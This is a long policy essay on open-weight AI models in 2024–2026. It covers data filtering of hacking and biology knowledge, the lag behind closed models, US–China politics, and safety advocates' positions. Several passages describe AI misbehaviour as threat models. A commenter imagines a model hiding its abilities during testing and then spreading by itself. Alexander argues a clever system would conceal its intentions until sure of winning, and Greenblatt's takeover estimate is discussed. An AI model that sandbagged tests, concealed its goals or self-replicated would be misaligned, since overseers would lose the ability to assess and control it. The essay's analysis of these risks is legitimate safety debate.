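Dangerous biology is specialised knowledge that a developer can largely separate from the rest of what a model learns, but hacking is much harder to separate. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by further training its open-weight model Kimi K3. During this training the model became steadily better at breaking into software, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it that. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the gain to security material mixed in with general coding data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

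Moonshot measured the effect with a test in which a model must write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that a version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The further training therefore raised the score by about 57 percentage points, and removing the hacking material lowered it by 9.5, or one sixth of that gain.

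The likely reason, as the gpt-oss tests had already suggested, is that hacking depends heavily on general skills. A developer who removes training material on hacking but keeps material on programming leaves most of the hacking ability in place, and more of it remains as the model gets better at programming.

Moonshot began removing material only after Kimi K3 had finished pretraining, so the case does not test filtering from the start. Filtering the whole collection might have done more. On the other hand, the 81% applies to the model as released, and somebody could fine-tune it on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

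Moonshot wanted only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash already solved 85.7% of the tasks. The cut put Kimi K3.1 Pro below that mark instead of above it. Moonshot was in effect applying the marginal-risk test, with a baseline model that could already break most of the software it was given.

### Modular training

Filtering training data requires the developer to decide before training which subjects are too dangerous. If the developer discovers a danger later, it may need to retrain the model. Filtering also removes that knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers.

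Modular training is meant to avoid both problems. In principle, the developer steers what the model learns about a dangerous subject into a separate part of the network, and can then run the whole model for trusted customers and publish it without that part. Anthropic, which says it does not want a ban on open weights, cites its research on this approach with the company AE Studio.

Modular training should make protection cheaper without making it much stronger. Once the dangerous part is removed, an attacker can retrain the published model or give it the missing text, much as with a filtered model. The dangerous knowledge also has to separate cleanly from the rest. That is plausible for the details of particular viruses, but the Kimi result suggests that hacking ability would be spread throughout the model's knowledge of code. O'Brien and colleagues described a simpler alternative for developers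 of closed models, who could filter the model and give only trusted users a version connected to a library of sensitive documents.

### What researchers still have to solve

Casper and colleagues listed 16 open technical problems, which the table summarises. Their group included people from both sides of the dispute: Yoshua Bengio; Elizabeth Seger, lead author of the fullest case for withholding weights; and Rishi Bommasani, who helped devise the marginal-risk test.

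| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which dangers filtering works against; how to filter across languages, media and model sizes; how the content of training data produces abilities |
| Tamper-resistant training | How to make unlearning last; how to implant false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop models from using harmful text that they find or receive |
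| Tests under tampering | How to build common benchmarks; which modifications to try; how to identify the attacks and defences that matter; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How to protect the part of a model that a developer keeps back; how to make such split models fast enough; whether special hardware or encryption could help |
| Tracing models | How to make watermarks survive modification; how to work out which model another descends from; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

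Several of these problems are hard for practical reasons. A developer may not learn that a filter failed until the end of a long and expensive training run. If it publishes most of a model but keeps a few small layers on its own servers, attackers can often reconstruct the missing layers. Encrypted models are practical only up to tens of millions of weights. Proof that a developer left certain data out would greatly help a regulator, but producing it takes too much computation for large models.

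Developers also report little about their safeguards. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what an attacker could turn the model into. Developers may have done more than they reported, but without fuller documentation, outsiders cannot tell whether a data filter worked and other developers cannot learn from it.

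### How far these methods move the danger point

In biology, filtering could probably make some models safe to publish that would otherwise be too dangerous. The misuse argument is mostly about beginners, and a beginner who downloads a well-filtered model gets much less help. Anderljung and colleagues proposed requiring developers to prove a model safe before publishing it. In 2023 developers had almost no way to do this, but they can now try to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability and does not easily regain it.

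Filtering protects less well against skilled groups, and a single such group could restore the missing knowledge and post the result for beginners to download. Others would probably copy that version, given the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face. This is another reason to judge a filtered model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, as Tse and colleagues recommended.

It is unclear whether the protection will hold up as models improve. In the experiments on medicine and proteins, it grew with model size, but only among small models. Casper and colleagues worried instead that larger models, which learn more from each example, may need much more thorough filtering. A more capable model will also make better use of any document a user supplies. The next experiments should use models near the frontier, which only a few companies and governments can afford to train.

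Filtering has so far set back models' hacking ability by less than one generation. Moonshot gave up a sixth of the improvement in hacking between two successive models, and the version it released was still far ahead of the older one. Filtering offers even less protection against loss of control, because the abilities that would let a system escape oversight, such as planning and carrying out long tasks, also make it useful.

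Özcan and colleagues thought it far too early to dismiss these methods, and wanted them used alongside stronger societal defences and common standards for release. That seems right for biology, where filtering may give people time to improve DNA screening and disease surveillance. But in hacking, defenders will have to rely mainly on fixing software faster.

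## Whether a restriction could hold

The rules described so far all apply only to developers in one country or a group of allies, so they can only delay the spread of an ability that a company elsewhere can publish. The delay lasts from when a covered developer would have published until someone else publishes an equally good model. It may last years, or there may be no delay.

### Measuring the lag

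Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones give a rough idea of how long such a delay could be. Researchers take a score that combines many tests, find the best open-weight model, and look back for the first closed model that scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the top open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points, which Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

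A lag measured this way grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and neither model changed in the following month.

Averaging over many days gives a steadier estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. Because test scores are noisy, Epoch recalculated its index many times from random samples of the results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher at least 5% of the time. The average lag was four months, or six under a stricter rule that required the open model to have the higher score.

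The lag has usually been longer in hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), with earlier closed models. On short, separate tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and on long attacks against practice networks, it matched one released almost seven months before it. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

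| Who measured | Ability | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

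How far open-weight models lag closed ones can depend heavily on the test. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of detecting software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, which is closer to what an attacker needs, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

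General indices also differ. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported a different Artificial Analysis index, on which the model scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

Epoch suspects that its figure is too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. AISI's figure may be slightly too high, since its testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open models.

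### MIRI's forecast

In its March 2024 comments to NTIA, MIRI used one pair of models to estimate how far open models lagged behind closed ones. OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and Mistral published Mixtral 8x7B, which seemed about as capable, in December 2023. MIRI rounded the 21-month gap to two years and concluded that people might be able to download models similar to the closed models of March 2024 by early 2026. MIRI admitted that the calculation was naive. It assumed that the two models were equally capable and that the lag would stay the same.

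The first assumption is debatable. The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged four tests and thought open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later version of GPT-3.5, only when Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. On Raschka's index, the same model was only 71 days behind the best closed models.

The second assumption was wrong, and the forecast came true more than a year early. DeepSeek's V3, published in December 2024, matched Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 9.8 months after Opus was released, according to the tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Opus was among the best closed models when MIRI wrote. Epoch's index also puts V3 ahead of the original GPT-4, at 133 points to 126. By early 2026 open models were far past the level MIRI had in mind. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released that January, scored 148, which is 22 points above GPT-4, while the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about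 8 points.

In the same consultation, Withers expected the lag to grow because training was becoming too expensive for several laboratories, leading developers were publishing less about their methods, and good training data were getting scarce. Mistral had also just released its newest model, Mistral Large, only through an API. These were sensible reasons, but the tracker shows the lag peaking near ten months with DeepSeek V3 and then shrinking to between two and three and a half months.

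The lag stayed short partly because training came to need less compute, as MIRI had foreseen. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, a little over a quarter of its estimate for GPT-4. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, could do that in about a week. The total is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and about a seventeenth of California's 10^26. Neither threshold would have covered Kimi K2.5, one of the best open models of its time, even if the laws had applied in China.

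Forecasts have also overestimated how quickly open models would catch up. In *Prediction*, a post for the AI company Doubleword, Jamie Dborin extrapolated the shrinking gap between open models and the frontier and predicted that an open model would close it on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open model was three months behind.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

When safety advocates first asked for limits in 2023, the most prominent publisher of powerful weights was Meta, an American company that Congress could regulate. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which showed that Congress's power over Meta might matter little. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch found that it rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, and CyberScoop recalled that its release caused a panic in US markets.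 On Raschka's index it was 130 days behind.

The House Select Committee on China responded that April. According to HSToday's summary, the committee thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. It also reported that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that the US had barred from export to China. Gizmodo reported that part of the evidence came from OpenAI, a competitor, which told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its protections to extract its models' reasoning. The committee wanted tighter export controls and wanted the government to prepare for "strategic surprise" in case they failed.

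Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish its weights within days. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it ranked first for front-end coding, ahead of the best American models, at a much lower price. The newsletter Interconnects expected it to bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since DeepSeek's R1. In its view, DeepSeek had moved to reasoning models faster than many American companies, whereas Moonshot had scaled up well-known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and practice environments, with far fewer resources than its American rivals. A lead that rests on one new idea may fade, but companies in many countries can steadily improve known methods.

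Moonshot also had a practical reason to publish K3's weights. It stopped accepting subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explained in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing them would let other companies run K3 on their own machines and spread it far beyond what Moonshot could serve.

### The American response

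The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, less than six weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3. Copying Fable's answers in that time might have improved the last stage of K3's training, but it probably doesn't explain the whole model.

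The administration also considered acting against open models themselves, which prompted Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies to sign their July letter defending open weights. Amodei did not sign, but he also opposed a ban on Chinese models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* quotes his argument that a ban would do little about the real threat because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all powerful models.

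To compete with Chinese models, Congress advanced a bill in September that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

On 20 November the chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into the use of Chinese models by American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They compared the models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American telephone carriers kept buying after Congress warned about it in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expected models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products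 without disclosing where it came from (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a standard list of the AI components in a product, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). These measures address the risks of depending on a foreign supplier or running a model with hidden flaws. They do little about criminals, who aren't bound by federal contract rules, yet the chairmen's own evidence of harm was about criminals. Within days in late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports the chairmen cited, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

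### Is restriction futile?

In April 2026, Anthropic kept its closed model Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. In June, Tom Uren (2026) argued in Lawfare that open models had made the debate over Mythos moot. He read a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that nobody could now confine such abilities to well-meaning users.

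The December figures support Uren on a rule that covered only American weights. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 on Raschka's index and was 177 days behind the frontier. Amazon published it on 1 December, four weeks after Moonshot published a model that scored 337. A US law that kept Ergo private would therefore not have delayed public access to a model that capable. Extending the law to allied countries would not have changed this, because Moonshot is in China.

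An American restriction on closed models shows another drawback. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically check nationality on a shared cloud service, so it switched off both models worldwide. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the order as proof that customers could not rely on American models. About 100 security leaders protested that the government had taken the best tools from defenders. Some weeks later GLM-5.2 analysed a break-in at Hugging Face, after American closed models had refused to examine the attacker's code.

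The episode shows how quickly a foreign model can replace a restricted one for ordinary work, but not that the two were equally dangerous. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The order therefore kept the most dangerous abilities out of reach for a while, including for defenders.

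The futility argument is also weaker for other periods. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, five months before DeepSeek released V3. A US rule against Meta's release might have delayed open models of that quality by about five months, and perhaps longer, since Chinese laboratories had been borrowing from the design of earlier Llama models. If Congress succeeds in putting American companies back in front in open models, as the two chairmen want, a rule on American weights could again cause such a delay.

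### What the lag is worth

AISI called the lag "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models first, an idea similar to NTIA's policymaking runway. Mythos Preview gives a measure of how long the lag lasts. Anthropic offered vetted organisations early use of its hacking-capable models to find and repair flaws. In September, by the House chairmen's account, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks at a comparable level, so defenders had had about five months. The chairmen concluded that the US could no longer assume that Chinese models were safely six months behind in hacking.

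Five months is long enough to fix a great deal of software, but not to get every fix installed. In October, Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A published fix shows attackers where to look, so defenders need to deliver fixes to users sooner after publishing them.

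The same lag of a few months gives defenders much less help in biology than in cybersecurity. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI set. Because defences against epidemics improve much more slowly than software, a government that starts preparing when a closed model becomes dangerous will probably finish too late.

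Officials also cannot count on having the same amount of time again. AISI warned that its results, which included closed models only up to February 2026, did not predict whether open models would match the larger jumps in April.

### Chips, copying and agreement

A government can try to lengthen the lag by limiting open developers' access to what they need to catch up. Chips are the most promising target because, unlike weights, they are physical goods that few companies can make. In spring 2026 the House Select Committee on China concluded that the US and its allies still controlled the key supplies, and that China could not make advanced AI chips at the scale it wanted. The committee said gaps in policy and enforcement had limited the effect so far. Yusuf Mahmood told the committee in April that China was generally thought to be about seven months behind, and that its successes owed much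 to stolen technology.

Chip controls would slow Chinese developers whether or not they published their models, and the controls don't require Beijing's cooperation. But the estimate for Kimi K2.5 suggests that the main training run for a strong open model needs few chips by American standards. Controls probably do more to limit experiments and the number of customers a company can serve. The limit on customers may backfire, because a shortage of computing power was one reason Moonshot let others run K3. Tighter controls could therefore slow Chinese developers while making them more eager to publish their models.

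Acting against distillation is easier, since closed developers can watch for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions. It would lengthen the lag a lot if Chinese progress depends mainly on copying, as the House chairmen believe, but only a little if it comes mostly from the ordinary engineering that Interconnects described. American companies that lose customers to Chinese models benefit when people believe the copying explanation, but it could still be true.

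Only an agreement that includes China could stop Chinese companies from publishing dangerous weights. China's State Council has told its industry to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House report, so joining would mean giving up a policy Beijing values. There are signs that it might accept limits on the most advanced models. The chairmen noted reports that Beijing had considered restricting foreign access to them. Alibaba has offered Qwen3-Max only through an API. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, although the weights are now public.

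Such an agreement would be easier to check than one on training. A company can train a model in secret, but everyone can see when it publishes the weights, and other governments could download the model and test it. Governments would still have to agree on which abilities are too dangerous and how to test for them. They would also have to deal with anonymous leaks, which they could punish but not reverse. At present few countries have companies that can train a model near the frontier, but as training gets cheaper, more countries would have to sign.

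## How safety advocates' demands narrowed, 2024 to 2026

Many safety advocates had begun to ask for less before DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Senator Wiener weakened SB 1047 several times before the governor vetoed it. His next bill, SB 53, let developers decide whether to publish their model weights. In 2026, *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposed that governments set the danger thresholds but that most models stay open.

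Members of Congress were also careful with open models in July 2026. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the first version of the FRONTIER Act as essentially a federal copy of the California and New York laws. Around the same time, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers in a crisis. It would cover only models that a company hosts, not downloaded copies. Two years earlier, a similar requirement in SB 1047 had alarmed open-model developers more than anything else in the bill.

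Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that every bill motivated by AI safety had tried to minimise its effect on open models. That is true of SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act but overstated for SB 1047, whose final text would still have stopped a developer from publishing a model that was dangerous without its safeguards.

### Greenblatt's case against campaigning

Some safety advocates went further and argued that the movement should not campaign against open weights at all, at least for now. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, made the most detailed argument in June 2025, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*. Anthropic had just tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because of the danger of biological weapons. Greenblatt thought that other companies had models that could significantly help amateurs make such weapons, or soon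 would. He asked whether people worried about AI should oppose publishing the weights of such a model.

Greenblatt estimated that publishing such weights would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody published them and closed models had good safeguards. Nearly all of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic, and in most years nobody would die. He used COVID-19, which he said killed around 30 million people, as his example, and thought that open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%.

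Thirty million deaths times 0.1% is 30,000 a year, less than Greenblatt's total of 100,000. To reach 100,000, the extra chance would have to be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. He may have assumed the higher death toll, since he stressed that a few extreme events account for much of the expected harm. If one such pandemic in 14 killed a billion people and the others killed 30 million each, the average would be about 99 million. He also worried that one well-publicised attack could inspire many others. He did not show his calculation. He called the estimate quite uncertain, though he understood it to be similar to those of experts in the field.

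Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that open weights would add that much more to the economy than the same model offered through an API, so he thought publication would do net harm on an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With 30,000 deaths a year, the damage falls to between $30 billion and $300 billion, and that conclusion becomes less certain.

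He nevertheless concluded that the benefits of publication probably outweighed the harms, because he was most worried about a different danger, that AI systems able to do all human intellectual work would take control from people. He argued that open weights would reduce this danger by helping researchers outside the companies study how to control AI. He also thought that capable open models would make the public and governments more aware of what AI can do, which might also help prevent a small group from using AI to seize power.

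Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and thought that AI might kill about 20% of humanity in expectation. In a population of 8 billion, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths, or 16,000 times his estimate of yearly deaths from open models. By his estimates, a year of publishing open models would save more lives than it took if it reduced those 1.6 billion expected deaths by more than one part in 16,000.

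Nobody could measure an effect that small, and it could easily go the other way. Open models also help outside researchers build more capable systems, which Greenblatt thought was probably bad. He judged the research and awareness more valuable, but said a full justification depended on difficult quantitative questions that he would not work through. His conclusion also depends heavily on his fear of a takeover. For someone who expects AI to kill 0.1% of humanity, or 8 million people, a year of publication would have to cut that risk by one part in 80, which is much harder to believe. Greenblatt wrote that the trade would probably not be worthwhile if he expected governments and companies to handle the later risks well, and that the benefits would shrink a lot if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

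### Where Greenblatt would draw the line

He did not want anyone to campaign for publication either. He called the deaths "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and thought a company that published such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. In his view, an impartial body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, could legitimately make the choice.

He advised people worried about a takeover not to urge companies to adopt a rule against publishing models that help amateurs make weapons, and not to attack a particular release as harmful on those grounds. Open weights are popular, so fighting their supporters would be politically damaging, and he thought it would be a fight for the wrong outcome. He considered it fair to criticise a company that broke its own safety policy, ran poor tests, or weakened its policy without explaining why. A campaigner who followed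 this advice could object if Meta broke a promise not to publish a dangerous model, but could not object to the publication itself. That distinction would be hard to maintain in public, because journalists would first ask why the promise mattered.

Greenblatt would oppose publishing more capable models. He thought it would probably be bad once models could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves to new computers and keep running without human help. He was less certain about models that speed up research into new biological weapons, though he expected the danger from them to be much greater. He also opposed publishing a model whose design would reveal important methods rivals did not yet know.

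Even then, he was not sure campaigning would help, because he guessed that large companies and governments would mostly stop publishing such models on their own. He rejected the idea of opposing early releases to set a precedent for later ones, because advocates would be starting a big fight over a demand they did not fully believe in.

Moonshot's conduct gives some reason to doubt his guess about companies. Kimi K3 had designed a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). That does not show that K3 speeds up AI research by half, but it is close enough to his first condition that somebody should have measured the speedup before Moonshot published the weights.

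In the meantime, he wanted less burdensome precautions. He wanted developers to remove virology from the training data of open models, which he thought might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and to put strong safeguards on closed models. He expected better screening of DNA orders, with serious checks on customers, to remove most of the risk at that level of AI ability, but not once AI could do advanced weapons research.

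### What his readers answered

Commenters criticized the argument from both sides. One found very little safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's large models. Researchers were mostly using much smaller models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, which would become dangerous later than the largest ones. This is the strongest objection, because it implies that developers could publish small models and keep the large ones private without losing much of the research. Greenblatt answered that researchers did use a 70-billion-weight Llama model and would increasingly use bigger ones, but he accepted that further open models might matter little for research.

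Others thought Greenblatt had underestimated the dangers. One thought 0.1% was too low. Another suggested that a wave of biological attacks would make societies decide less well at a critical time, and that North Korea could fine-tune a leading model even though it probably cannot build one. Greenblatt tentatively agreed with that commenter. A further reply described how publication could lead straight to a takeover if a dangerous model hid its abilities during testing, was published, and then spread by itself. The same commenter wanted some people to say in advance that such releases were a terrible idea, so that the public would trust those people after something went wrong.

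Sceptics doubted the danger itself. One pointed out that terrorists already have many cheap ways to do great damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify the low probabilities he had assumed. Another called the whole subject self-serving, because the companies that warn about open models also sell closed ones, and compared it with governments' attempts to suppress encryption. That charge fits Greenblatt's own argument poorly, since he was advising his allies not to fight open models.

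### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 without relying on the research benefits. He argued that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, sometimes too strongly, once a small one has happened. He therefore thought campaigners should spend their limited influence on early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

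He argued that AI takeover meets that condition because a clever system would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, and preparing for it could take years of research. In his view, criminal hacking does not meet it, because criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would then step in long before the internet collapsed.

Biological attacks were his hardest case. He noted that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody, and that agents such as anthrax and ricin do not spread widely from person to person. He expected AI to make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack that killed two people instead of one would be enough to frighten governments into a ban.

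Alexander acknowledged that there might be no warning, because such attacks are so rare and AI is improving so quickly that nobody might attempt one while the help from AI was still small. To illustrate with invented numbers, if somebody makes a serious attempt once every five years on average, at random times, and AI takes two years to go from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it by a thousand, the chance of no warning in those two years is about 67%. Alexander thought that AI would also make attempts more frequent, but if it doubled their number, the chance would still be about 45%. His second answer was that hacking alone would get governments' attention.

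He did not address the larger problem that a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but would not remove the model the attacker had used. Waiting for a small disaster works well when governments can remove its cause, as they can by grounding a type of aircraft after a crash.

Events in the autumn also differed from Alexander's prediction about hacking. The two House chairmen who publicised the attack on South Korea's banks, which involved a DeepSeek model, did not ask for a ban on open weights. This is only one episode, and the damage may have been too small to count as the shock he had in mind, but it suggests that governments may tolerate considerable harm before they act.

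He also stayed neutral because he thought that supporters of open weights were numerous, completely convinced they were right and certain to win a fight held in advance, so the safety movement would lose its goodwill for nothing. He thought they had a point, too, because anyone who depends on a company's model has to accept the company's rules. He ended by joking, "if this ends up destroying the world, sorry, I meant well".

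### The industry letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, as the Trump administration considered action against Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share a letter supporting open weights from 25 companies, including Microsoft and Palantir (Fortune, 2026). Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the companies argued that open weights let start-ups and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, increase competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They added that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because criminals can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. They asked Washington to expand access to computing power, pay for shared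 data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They defended distillation as an ordinary technique but accepted targeted legal action against unlawful copying.

The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* noted that most of the letter's signatories had business interests in open models, that Microsoft and Google sell access to them, and that many signatories wanted to limit the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that all sides kept the debate shallow to avoid inconvenient complications. EleutherAI and Mozilla, which had defended openness for years, also signed, so the letter was not only marketing.

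OpenAI and Google were not among the letter's first signatories but signed within days. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. After OpenAI signed, The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentioned reports that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights. OpenAI's signature is therefore weak evidence of what it wants from government.

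### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic never signed. Axios reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business. On 27 July Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that it had never advocated a ban on open weights. His 2023 Senate testimony supports that claim.

The greater fear in his post is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. He wrote that this danger does not depend on whether anyone can download the models, and that the worst of them might be one that China trains in secret for its army. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models, or that the models will not behave as intended. He thought that open weights could make this worse, and that the right answer was compulsory testing for hacking, biological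 and alignment risks. The tests would apply to all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but not to the less capable ones that start-ups and universities make. He thought the tests would work only if China took part, and that it might do so to prevent biological attacks.

Amodei agreed with the letter about access, customers' control and, for some uses, competition. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. A capable model might quickly show someone how to turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to buy, while a vaccination campaign takes years. He wanted such questions settled by tests rather than by either side's assumptions.

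### Whether compulsory tests would be a ban

Mike Masnick rejected this account in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, published on the technology blog Techdirt (2026). He argued that Amodei opposed a ban in name but wanted to prohibit "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". In his view, action against distillation hurt cheaper competitors without improving safety, because tests would catch a dangerous ability however a model had acquired it. He also argued that compulsory tests tend to become expensive paperwork that only large companies can manage.

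The complaint about distillation is mistaken about Amodei's purpose. He proposed that measure, along with chip controls, mainly to keep China from overtaking the United States, not to stop criminals. It would still protect Anthropic's sales, so readers can reasonably discount his assurance that protecting them was never his goal. The exemption for less capable models addresses much of the complaint about cost, though a small company that reached the frontier would have to pay for the tests.

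Neither complaint addresses the main way equal treatment could still restrict open weights. A closed model that could help a beginner make a weapon can pass a safety test because of its filters and monitoring, while an equally capable open model would fail a properly run test. At that level of ability, a compulsory test acts as a ban on open weights, like the proof of safety that Anderljung and colleagues wanted in 2023. For less capable models, it only adds a cost.

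Amodei praised open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" but did not say what should happen to those that do. Alexander noticed the omission and wrote that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Anthropic seemed to leave readers to draw the obvious conclusion. By September, according to one American developer, Z.ai's newest open model had such abilities. A strict test would probably have kept such a model private, although Amodei had not proposed banning open models as a category.

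People without a model to sell made similar proposals. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggested requiring companies to pass safety tests before selling any model in the United States, including Chinese open ones. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that developers should reduce the risks of their models whether or not they publish the weights. Anthropic also supported requirements that would cost it money. Axios reported that the company backed a version of a Massachusetts bill with independent tests every six months and penalties for noncompliance, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version that had neither.

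### Advocates who kept or hardened their demands

Several groups asked for much more than tests, but they wanted to restrict training rather than publication. In October 2024 the campaign group PauseAI (2024) called for a halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4 until people knew how to build such systems safely and control them democratically. DeepSeek's V3 passed that level two months later, so the pause would have prevented the leading models of 2025 and 2026, both open and closed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records that in 2023 Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a worldwide limit on training computation.

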